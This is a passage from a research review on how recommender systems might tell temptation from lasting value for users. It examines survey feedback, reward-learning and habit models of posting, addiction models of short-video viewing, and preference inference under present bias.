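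A more basic problem is that Kuaishou's question appears while the video is still playing, once the user has watched seven seconds or half of it. Li and colleagues chose this timing to record the immediate experience. But someone watching at one in the morning may be entirely satisfied with the video and regret the next day how they spent the evening. The rule also means that people who skip within a few seconds are rarely asked.

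Facebook asks people how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules of thumb labelled a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item surveys improve retention, but Meta reports that this one did. However, a video can match someone's interests without giving them lasting value. For example, a person can be very interested in celebrity gossip and still wish to see less of it.

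The wording of a question also matters. Workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey results partly reflected what the company already wanted to demote, even though the survey appeared to leave that judgment to users.

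Platforms can also ask users about their lives as a whole, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad measures such as well-being typically shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Effects this small could hardly help a system learn which video to show next. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

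A designer can instead ask people in advance what they want to see, which makes their answers more like plans. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts as they would like to see them. Their rankings had less in common with the engagement-maximising order than random rankings did, and the difference in trustworthiness between the two orders was greatest near the top. The participants did not exclude opposing political views, although a feed built from stated preferences in the earlier Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues contained fewer of them.

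How a system asks users for their preferences affects whether they like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. Those interviewed preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. For those who used the form, the figures were 33% and 28%, not a significant difference.

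Relying on stated preferences mainly fails users who don't state any. On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Relying on stated preferences can also fail users who describe their ideal selves and then get a feed of serious documentaries that they don't want to watch after a long shift.

### Lasting value as the objective

The net benefit in the table is closest to what a designer would ideally maximise, because it values each item as the user would on reflection and subtracts what the user gave up. Uğurel and Yabe turn a similar idea into two rules for recommending outings. One rule allows a suggestion only if the outing will probably be worth more than the cost of getting there. The other allows it only if the user can expect to lose little by accepting it instead of the best outing available.

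Whether a recommendation is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. The bedtime clip from the start of the report has some value, but less than the sleep it displaced. Neither watch time nor a satisfaction survey about the clip accounts for the lost sleep.

The drawback is that nobody can observe lasting value or the outside option directly. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers, partly because nobody can observe what a user of a real system would have experienced without the recommendation. A platform has to estimate both from behaviour and a few survey answers. These estimates are likely to be worst for new users and for people unlike the majority, who may then get a feed based on what other people regret.

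### Who decides what is good for the user

Better estimates would not settle whose standard the system should apply. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender research has skipped this question. The usual justification for recommenders is that they satisfy people's preferences and so make them better off, but the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

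*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the dispute as a meeting of executives at a fictional technology company. A libertarian wants to maximise engagement, but also to check occasionally by asking people whether they are doing what they most want to do. A user researcher wants to have people review their past activity and to minimise their regret. An ethicist wants to draw on the experience of older users and on what psychologists and philosophers know about good lives. Broadly, the libertarian defers to users' choices, the researcher to their reflection, and the ethicist to an outside measure of well-being.

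The libertarian objects that both rivals are paternalistic. Well-educated designers in Silicon Valley have no standing to decide that poetry is better for people than cat videos, and overriding what someone wants now in favour of what an imagined ideal self would want is disrespectful. People are also entitled to fall short of their own ideals, and sometimes they just want to indulge. The ethicist adds a doubt about regret, since a person who regrets the life they chose might have regretted the alternative even more.

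The main reply is that designers can use the user's own standard. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe preferences about preferences, such as a guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film but wishes they did not. Showing that person fewer such films need not impose the designer's taste. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, makes a similar argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people have and those they endorse on reflection. A user who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or turned away to talk to their spouse. Brown concludes that a recommender that respects people's considered wishes can hardly avoid asking users what those wishes are. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the people who set binding limits on their own phone use were acting on such wishes.

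A second reply is that deferring to behaviour is not neutral. When the two selves in the model disagree, the impulsive one acts first, so a system trained on watch time favours its choices. Platforms already override engagement signals when they demote clickbait. A designer cannot avoid the choice by adding up everyone's preferences, because someone must first decide what people vote on, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out.

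These replies justify helping people do what they themselves want. They give much less support to a designer who steers everyone towards an expert's idea of a good life, or who infers regret without asking. In the model, at a moreishness of 0.8, a user with an outside option of 1 gains nothing from the feed. Someone who is ill at home, with an outside option of 0.5, sees the same six items and gains 3. If such a designer withdrew the feed from both, the second user would lose 3 and the first would be no better off.

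Users' considered judgement is therefore the most defensible objective, provided they can overrule the system's estimate of it. Retention is a useful check, because a feed that people abandon is probably not serving them. Measures of well-being are too insensitive to train on but could reveal severe harm in particular groups.

This still leaves open which considered judgement to use. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether what a person really wants is their most recent answer or an average over the past day, week or year. Someone may decide on Monday to give up cat videos, watch them on Tuesday and be glad they did on Wednesday. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the long-run self's preferences as the real ones, but they assume this rather than derive it from their model.

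## Measuring how individual users respond to rewards

Designers need to estimate how each user responds to rewards in order to increase long-term value for users who respond differently. Researchers have made the most progress with posting, because a platform's records contain both the reward (the likes on each post) and the response (how soon the user posts again). Watching a video is also rewarding, but nobody can count that reward as they can count likes.

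### The delay before the next post

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) examined whether people post faster on social media when they have been getting more reward, as laboratory rats press a lever faster when they have been getting more food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

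In their model, a person balances two costs. Posting again soon takes effort, and waiting means missing likes that another post would have earned. The total cost is

effort cost ÷ gap + average reward × gap,

where the gap is the time between two posts and the effort cost differs from person to person. The total is smallest when the gap equals the square root of (effort cost ÷ average reward). With invented figures, someone with an effort cost of 4 and an average reward of 1 a day does best by posting every 2 days. If the average reward rises to 4, the best gap is 1 day. The modelled person finds a good gap by trial and error. After each post, a prediction error (the likes received minus both costs) shifts the estimate of the average reward and the usual gap, and the learning rate sets the size of the shifts.

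To fit the model to one person's record, a researcher picks trial values for the learning rate, the effort cost and the initial gap. The model then goes through the posts in order and produces an expected gap before each one. Real gaps scatter widely around what the model expects, so it assumes an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare. Each actual gap then gets a score for how probable it was:

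score = (1 ÷ expected gap) × e^(−actual gap ÷ expected gap)

If the person posts again after 1 day, trial values that give an expected gap of 2 days score 0.30, while those that give 4 days score 0.19. The researcher multiplies the scores for all posts, and a computer searches for the trial values with the highest product.

A model with more adjustable values will usually fit past data better, whether or not it is right. Lindström and colleagues therefore compared their learning model with a simpler one, in which each person posts at a constant average rate, and applied a penalty for each extra value. The learning model still did better for about 70% of the Instagram users. People on Instagram posted about 18% (roughly 8 hours) sooner when their average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

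These records alone cannot prove that likes cause faster posting, since someone on an exciting holiday may post more often and also share better posts, which attract more likes. In an experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. They took about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19.

Users also fell into four groups based on these estimates. One group had low learning rates and hardly responded to likes, so the constant-rate model described them better. Two other groups posted readily in response to likes but differed in their combinations of learning rate and effort cost. Lindström and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such differences, for example by making posting take more effort for people whose effort cost is low.

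### Adolescents and adults

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the same model to 16,613 Instagram users, with data from 2014 and 2015. They compared 7,718 users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 with 8,895 users in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, while their effort cost did not differ significantly. A higher learning rate works in both directions. Adolescents post sooner when likes come in, and they also lose interest sooner when likes stop.

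The average learning rate was 44% higher in adolescents than in adults, but this was a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations because estimated rates varied so much within each age group. Together, the two figures imply a standard deviation more than five times the adult average. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. A platform that treated every teenager as highly sensitive to likes would therefore be wrong about many of them.

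The researchers also ran an experiment on mood with 92 adolescents and 102 adults. For seven minutes, participants posted memes that earned 28 to 34 likes each, and for the next seven minutes the available memes earned 6 to 18. After the likes dropped, mood on a 100-point scale fell by 6.0 points among adolescents and 2.7 among adults. At the end of the session, adolescents' mood was 5.3 points lower than at the start, and adults' mood was 1.2 points higher.

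The researchers had also expected adolescents to post less after the drop, but they found no such effect on posting speed. Likes can therefore change how someone feels without changing the posting record, so a model fitted to that record would miss the change. Everyone had the generous half first, so the adolescents' reaction to the drop may partly reflect getting bored with posting memes sooner than adults did.

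### Reward learning and habit

Some people post every morning regardless of how many likes yesterday's post got. In the dispute over social media addiction, critics argue that most heavy use is habitual in this way. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues built a model that estimates how much of each person's posting is habit and how much is a response to likes (*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, 2026).

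The model keeps two running averages, the likes a person expects and their habitual gap, and updates both by prediction error. After each post, expected likes move part of the way towards the likes received, and the habitual gap moves part of the way towards the latest gap. A reward learning rate and an action learning rate set how far each one moves. Likes affect only the first average. Dividing the effort cost by the expected likes gives a reward-based gap, which shrinks as expected likes rise. The model then mixes the two gaps:

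expected gap = habit weight × habitual gap + (1 − habit weight) × reward-based gap

The habit weight, usually between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a person repeats past behaviour regardless of reward. Suppose someone posts every 2 days, expects 10 likes per post and has an effort cost of 20, so their habit-based and reward-based gaps between posts are both 2 days. If one post then gets 30 likes and their reward learning rate is 0.5, they now expect 20 likes, and the reward-based gap falls to 1 day. They would post again after 1.2 days on average with a habit weight of 0.2, and after 1.8 days with a habit weight of 0.8.

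Turner and colleagues fitted this model and six alternatives to the records of 2,696 Twitter users who had volunteered for an online well-being survey. Each user had posted at least 80 times in the year around the survey. The researchers first explored the data from 1,138 users, then publicly registered their analysis plan and repeated the analysis on the other 1,558.

| Model | What determines the expected gap |
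|---|---|
| Fixed | A constant for each person |
| Changing | A gradual drift over time, whatever the likes |
| Habit | The person's recent gaps |
| Reward learning, one rate | Recent likes |
| Reward learning, two rates | Recent likes, with separate rates for more and fewer likes than expected |
| Hybrid, one rate | Recent gaps and recent likes |
| Hybrid, two rates | Recent gaps and recent likes, with separate rates for more and fewer likes than expected |

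The hybrid models fitted best in both samples and also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The version with two learning rates fitted better in the first sample and the version with one rate fitted better in the second, so there is little evidence that people generally learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

Such a comparison shows only that one model does better than the others tested. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence of reward learning by testing whether people post again sooner after a post gets more likes than the average of their previous ten. People did post sooner, with a standardised effect of −0.031. The researchers then simulated posting records from each model. The three models without reward learning produced no such effect, the two pure reward models produced effects of −0.050 and −0.041, and the two hybrids produced effects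 of −0.011 and −0.016. Likes therefore influence when people post, and the hybrids probably underestimate how much.

Frequent posters had higher habit weights and posted at a steadier pace, but their reward learning rates were no different from other people's. Habit weight rose with age, but the correlation was only 0.06, so age accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Men had higher habit weights than women, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. The paper reports this difference as −1.03 standard deviations, but its confidence interval, from −0.206 to 0.001, fits a value of about −0.10.

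Hiding the like count may change the behaviour of someone who posts mainly for likes. Turner and colleagues point out that habitual posting calls for a different remedy, and changing the interface that prompts it is more likely to work. Because the hybrid can also generate behaviour, researchers could use it to test designs on simulated users with both systems.

The habit weight is an imperfect measure of habit, however. The model classes any steady posting pattern that doesn't change with likes as habitual, so a shopkeeper who deliberately announces the week's offers every Monday could look the same as someone who posts without thinking.

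Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. Many equate habit with model-free control, in which a person acts on values learned from past rewards. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) sets out this view, and *Motivational control of habits* (2025) uses the two labels together. Turner and colleagues instead treat model-free learning as the part of the model that responds to reward, and habit as repetition that involves no value. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) supports this separation, arguing that model-free learning depends entirely on rewards and so cannot capture behaviour that persists without them.

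The two views lead to different predictions about what would happen if a platform removed all likes. A purely model-free poster would learn from the missing likes and post less often, while a purely habitual one would keep posting at the same rate. When a study describes users as "habitual", the term may therefore refer to people who would respond slowly to a change in rewards or to people who would not respond at all.

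### Likes and mental health

Turner and colleagues found no relationship between well-being and the habit weight or either learning rate. A curved relationship in their first sample did not appear in the second. Their questionnaire measured happiness, which is only moderately related to negative feelings, and they say they cannot tell whether there is no link or their study lacked the statistical power to detect one.

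In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets to test whether people posted more on the day after their posts had received more likes on average. In all three datasets, this tendency was stronger in people with a reported diagnosis of depression or more severe symptoms. The result is surprising because laboratory studies usually find that depressed people respond less to rewards.

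The effects are small, with standardised values between 0.008 and 0.026, and they don't always mean that likes encourage depressed people to post. In the third dataset, the average user posted slightly less after a day with more likes (−0.017). Each standard deviation of depressive symptoms added 0.008 to this effect, so someone one standard deviation above average still posted slightly less (−0.009). In that dataset, greater sensitivity mostly meant a smaller drop in posting after more likes.

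These studies also don't show whether sensitivity to likes or poor mental health came first. *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?* (Huys and Orben, 2026), an editorial on the study, cites a preprint that followed people over time. In the preprint, greater sensitivity to likes predicted a later decline in mental health, but poorer mental health did not predict greater sensitivity. Huys and Orben add that researchers still know little about how pursuing short-term rewards affects mental health in the long run. Platforms therefore have some reason to study the users who respond most to likes, but no basis for diagnosing anyone from their posting record.

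### How far to trust one person's estimate

A difference between groups can be real even when the estimates for individuals are poor. Before analysing the Instagram data, da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated adolescent and adult users with known learning rates and about 70 posts each, then checked whether the fitting procedure could recover those rates. The correlation between the true and estimated rates was only 0.18. The difference between the two groups was still clear, because the errors average out over a thousand users in each group.

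A correlation of 0.18 is very low for personalisation. Suppose a platform wanted to protect the tenth of its users with the highest estimates from sudden drops in likes. If true and estimated rates both followed bell curves, these users' true rates would average only about 0.3 standard deviations above everyone else's mean. Many would be ordinary users whose estimates were high because of a few lucky or unlucky posts. The same noise can shrink the measured difference between groups, so the true gap between adolescents and adults may be larger than 0.08 standard deviations.

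Even in laboratories, where every participant does the same task, estimates vary from one session to the next. Researchers measure this with test–retest reliability, which is 1 for perfectly consistent scores and 0 if scores in the first session don't predict those in the second. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (2023) reports a reliability of 0.60 for the rate of learning from rewards, in a sample of 47 people. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023), in which people played a game repeatedly, reports 0.23 for learning from wins and 0.53 for learning from losses. These values were about as stable as a passing state such as mood, so some of the variation may come from real changes in the person.

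Better statistical methods can make these estimates somewhat more reliable. Across a range of tasks, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (2026) reports an average reliability of 0.43 when researchers estimated each person's values separately for each session, and 0.64 when a single model covered both sessions. A platform could apply the same principle by starting each user's estimate at the average for all users and moving it only as far as that user's record justifies. The estimate would then stay close to the average for someone with twenty posts but could move well away from it for someone with two thousand.

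### From posting to watching

Most recommendations affect what people watch, and there the reward is hidden. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to infer it from viewing records. They borrowed an economic theory in which past use of an addictive good builds up a stock that makes further use more attractive. The stock grows with use and fades over time:

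new stock = (1 − fading rate) × old stock + latest consumption

Consumption, C, is the time spent on a video in seconds, on a logarithmic scale so that each extra second counts for less. With T for the stock of past viewing, the value of watching is

aC − ½bC² + wCT,

where a is the initial appeal of watching, b is how quickly the viewer has had enough, and w is how strongly past viewing adds to the appeal. Xu and colleagues estimate the three numbers first for all users together and then for each user separately.

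The value peaks at C = (a + wT) ÷ b. For a hypothetical viewer with a = 2, b = 1 and w = 0.5, it peaks at C = 2, or 99 seconds of viewing, when there is no stock (T = 0). With a stock of 1 (T = 1), it peaks at C = 2.5, or 315 seconds. If w were 0, past viewing would make no difference. If w were negative, past viewing would make the person want to stop sooner.

The researchers fitted the model to two datasets of short-video viewing. One has about a million views by 10,000 volunteers, and the other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou. Average w was positive in both. The value of watching rose for the first 6.7 minutes of a session in the first dataset and the first 4.9 minutes in the second, then fell as viewers tired. When the researchers applied the same analysis to a shopping site, they found almost no such pattern.

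Users with fewer than 100 views had a w close to 0. Those with 100 to 200 views had the highest w, while those with more than 300 had a moderate w but took longer to tire. Xu and colleagues conclude that young people and women are more prone to addiction, but their figures do not establish this. The figures for women (50.7%) and men (49.3%) add up to 100%, as do those for the three age groups, so they appear to be each group's share of the users with a positive w. Such a share depends on how many members of the group are in the data, so it doesn't show how likely a member is to have a positive w.

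Xu and colleagues then trained AddictSim, a language model that predicts how long a given person will watch a given video. It learned first from the average values of a, b and w, and then from each user's own values. Its errors in predicting session length were 11% to 12% smaller than those of the best competing training method.

Xu and colleagues used AddictSim to test the effect of offering more variety. They applied two re-ranking methods to recorded sessions, moving less popular categories of video up. In the simulation, the peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w went from positive to negative. They recommend such methods to protect teenagers. However, no real user watched the reordered feeds, and AddictSim was trained on people's reactions to the original ones.

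### Addiction or momentum

Whether more variety would help depends on what w measures. In the economic theory, the stock builds up over a long history of use. Xu and colleagues count only viewing within a session, and they start a new session whenever a person stops watching for more than an hour. Someone who opens the app every night against their own wishes therefore starts each night with a stock of zero. Allcott and colleagues used a bonus to measure a habit that lasted for weeks after the payments ended, and w could not reflect a habit of that kind.

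Even within a session, the stock depends mostly on the last video. The researchers set the fading rate at 0.9, so if the stock fades as in the theory, the previous video counts in full, the one before it counts for a tenth, and the one before that for a hundredth. A positive w therefore shows little more than that people who watched a lot of the last video get more out of the next. They could be hooked, but they could also have a free half hour, or the app could have found a topic they enjoy.

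Xu and colleagues cannot observe how much a person values a video, so they estimate it by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the person watched. Watch time therefore appears on both sides of the equation, as part of the value and as the consumption that is supposed to explain it, and this overlap produces part of the fitted relationship. The measure also gives a high value to a video that someone watched to the end and regretted.

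The timing of the peak is weak evidence of addiction too. Xu and colleagues note that it resembles an earlier finding that students watched for 5.63 minutes per view on average, but that study was about video lectures, which few people would call addictive. One would also expect an ordinary viewer to lose interest after five or six minutes. And if w measured addiction, it would be odd for the heaviest viewers to have a lower w than moderate ones.

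Experiments on motivation give further reason for doubt. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, 2026) tested whether TikTok produces the strong "wanting" typical of drug addiction, in which people work hard for something even when they no longer enjoy it much. Participants chose whether to work for time on the app. In the first experiment, 95 people were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. The second compared 122 people who considered themselves addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not, and found no clear difference in wanting.

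The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok than for Netflix because people liked TikTok less, not because they wanted it more. The evidence that self-described addicts did not differ from the others is weak, since the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Gunschera and colleagues also did not estimate w for their participants. Still, their results make it harder to assume that a pattern in viewing times reflects the same process as drug addiction.

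For now, w is better understood as momentum within a session, which fits the re-ranking result. A car review in the middle of a run of cooking videos breaks the momentum, whether the viewer was scrolling compulsively or happily choosing a recipe for dinner. More variety would help the compulsive viewer but annoy the one choosing a recipe. Platforms could also use the same estimates to keep people watching, and Xu and colleagues suggest scheduling content for adults so that they keep returning without burning out.

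### What sensitivity to rewards leaves out

None of these numbers measures how strongly someone seeks short-term rewards. A learning rate describes how quickly a person's expectations change. The posting models don't include later benefits that a person might give up by posting, such as sleep, or earlier plans they might break.

Suppose two people have the same learning rate and both post sooner after a successful post. One is a musician promoting an album, who would happily have planned every post a week ahead. The other stays up checking for likes after deciding to go to bed. If the likes stopped, both would slow down equally quickly. A high learning rate could even protect the second person, who would give up sooner than someone with a strong habit.

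A user's sensitivity to likes may not predict how they respond to videos. Likes are approval from other people, while a video's appeal depends mostly on its content. Users who never post also receive no likes, so their sensitivity can't be measured this way. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted to scrolling, with the videos themselves as the reward, but this would require a measure of reward other than watch time.

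Time limits that people set in advance, as in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, could be used to test whether any of these numbers still helps identify short-term reward seeking. If people with a high w or a high habit weight also chose tighter limits, those numbers would be useful signs of unwanted use. None of these studies made that comparison.

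## Telling temptation from lasting value in behavioural data

A fitted learning rate or habit weight describes how someone reacts to rewards, but a recommender also has to identify which items are worth that person's time. Clicks alone are not enough to do this, because a click looks the same whether the person values the item or gave in to temptation.

Suppose two users each choose between a gossip clip and a language lesson. The clip gives 4 units of amusement now and nothing later. The lesson gives 1 unit now and a later benefit that differs between users. As in the bedtime case, each user multiplies later benefits by β when choosing, but would count them in full on reflection.

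| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.5 |
| Later benefit of the lesson | 2 | 4 |
| Clip, at the moment of choosing | 4 | 4 |
| Lesson, at the moment of choosing | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| Clip, on reflection | 4 | 4 |
| Lesson, on reflection | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

When they choose, both users value the clip at 4 and the lesson at 3. Real people don't always choose the option they value more, so researchers usually assume that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to e raised to its value. Both users then pick the clip 73% of the time. A longer log would let us estimate this percentage more precisely, but it wouldn't help us distinguish the two users, because their choices depend only on the product of β and the later benefit, which is 2 for both. Yet a system that followed each user's considered judgement would show the first user the clip and the second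 the lesson.

A choice made a day ahead would distinguish the two users, because β then discounts both items equally. The first user would plan to watch the clip and the second to take the lesson.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest of the theories that fit their behaviour equally well. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases the person has. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, since the planner may ignore the rewards.

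Three very simple explanations fit someone who watches gossip clips every night. The person may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. They may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they choose at each moment. Or they may always choose the option they want least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each of these three explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a little extra code, so hardly any explanation could be shorter. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Comparing program lengths also doesn't help distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its opposite, because reversing both the reward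 function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

The claim that a realistic explanation must be longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The rest is proved for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. A designer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or how they reason that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. One example is that choices made in advance count for more than choices made at midnight. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend is acting against their own interests.

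### Building the bias into the model

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that people are close to rational. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) also assume that all users want roughly the same thing, and treat the users' logs as if one person had produced them. They tested the method in simulations. A designer who made these assumptions about the two users above would conclude that everyone prefers gossip.

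Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead include the bias in the model. In their example, a person crosses a small map to find lunch, and the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The walker divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting. This hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of preference reversal as present bias. A naive walker sets off for the café but turns into the doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

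The algorithm evaluates many combinations of k, the values of the restaurants, and the walker's beliefs and randomness of choice. It gives more weight to those that make the observed walks more probable. In one test, the walker ended up at a doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

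Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The study also compares the algorithm's inferences only with other people's, because the walker is fictional and has no true preference to check them against.

The detour provides most of the evidence of temptation, because someone without a self-control problem has little reason to take it. But it can have other explanations. In another experiment, participants were not told whether the walker knew which restaurants were open, and both they and the algorithm rated mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences as more plausible than temptation. Similarly, a user who watches a dull video may not know that a better one is further down the feed. The nearest equivalents of a detour on a feed are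 muting an account, setting a time limit or following a direct link to avoid the home page, but autoplay gives users little opportunity to do any of these.

Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of each user's bias, a designer could not always recover what the user values, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Take the second user above, with β known to be 0.5. A lesson that counts as 3 at the moment of choosing could give 1 now and 4 later, or 3 now and nothing later. The user behaves identically in both cases, but on reflection the lesson is worth 5 in the first case and 3 in the second, compared with 4 for the clip. The theorem covers nearly every setting with a limited number of steps in which choices affect what happens next. It applies whenever the designer wants to weight the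 next step differently from the user, as correcting for present bias requires.

The designer also has to know whether users foresee that they will change their minds. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is 30. The person weights the immediate step by 1, the next by 1/2 and the one after that by 1/3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercise is the immediate step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, so they join and then go home, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. A user who never starts a language course may therefore have no interest in the language, or may want to learn it but expect to give up.

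Evans and colleagues can draw a conclusion because they restrict what the walker can value. They attach values to restaurants and, in the basic case, assume that the two doughnut shops on the map are equally good. A feed designer could similarly assume that lessons bring most of their benefit later and gossip brings most of its benefit immediately. With assumptions like these, a few observations per user may be enough, as the three walks were for Evans and colleagues. But the designer must know roughly when each item's benefits arrive, and must see the same user choose both near a temptation and far from it.

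Some users do not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. Treating the early choices as settled preferences would overestimate how much this person likes the other genres. What an observer can infer about such a user's preferences depends on how the user learns them.

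Their first type of learner has no regret in the technical sense that its average shortfall compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify what this learner likes best by copying its latest choice, but cannot in general tell by how much. Someone who settles on thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or far more. Their second type learns the true values over time but keeps choosing with some randomness, and how often it picks each option reveals the differences in value. Under the rule used earlier, a user who picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time values them 1 unit more, and one who does so 88% of the time values them 2 units more. The sizes of these differences matter to a designer because a recommendation has to beat the outside option as well as the other items.

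Both types learn from the reward that follows each choice, and both come to choose well as measured by that reward. If watching something is amusing tonight but leaves the user tired tomorrow, the user can learn efficiently to watch the wrong thing, and the method would then record a stable taste for it. Measuring the rates also requires each user to make many choices between the same kinds of item.

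Models of this kind can fail without anyone noticing, because the usual test is how well they predict new clicks. The two users in the table have identical click probabilities, so a model that mixes them up passes that test. Evans and colleagues make the same point about a smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still fail to represent the wish to quit.

### Inferring value from return visits

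Temptation and value can both bring people back, so counting return visits does not separate them. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of visits instead. It assumes that the pull of a tempting session fades quickly, while the effect of a valuable one lasts.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a way of describing events that make further events more likely, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. The intensity function gives the expected rate of visits at any moment:

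rate = base rate + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁ × time) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂ × time)]

The sum runs over the user's past visits, and "time" is the time since each one. The first term in the brackets is the effect of temptation, and the second is the effect of lasting value. b₁ and b₂ set how fast these effects fade, with b₁ assumed to be larger. a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that a session directly triggers through temptation and through lasting value. They depend on how well the session's content matches two sets of tastes estimated for each user, one for what tempts them and one for what they value.

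Agarwal and colleagues set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in most of their simulations. The example below uses those rates, with time measured in days and invented numbers for the other values. It shows how two sessions raise the visit rate.

| Extra visits per day | Just after the session | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Valuable session (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

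The tempting session and the valuable session each trigger 0.5 extra visits on average, so a retention measure that only counts visits would rate them equally. The tempting session brings most of its visits within hours, while the valuable one is still having an effect two days later.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits is enough to recover both sets of tastes. The proof uses the known fact that a sum of two exponential decays with different rates can be split into two such decays in only one way. Roughly, the long tail of the curve gives the size and speed of the slow effect, and subtracting that effect from the early part of the curve gives the size and speed of the fast one. Comparing sessions with different content then shows which features drive each effect.

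For the result to hold, the two effects must fade at different rates, the platform must already have a good numerical description of every item, and users must see varied enough content. What a user sees also must not depend on when they visited before, although a personalised feed normally changes with the user's history.

The proof shows only that a fast effect can be separated from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as lasting value depends on the assumption about fading. In this model, a habit that fades over weeks, like the one Allcott and colleagues measured, would look like lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addictive behaviour. The model can also miss lasting value, since someone who learns to fix a tap from one excellent video may have no reason to come back.

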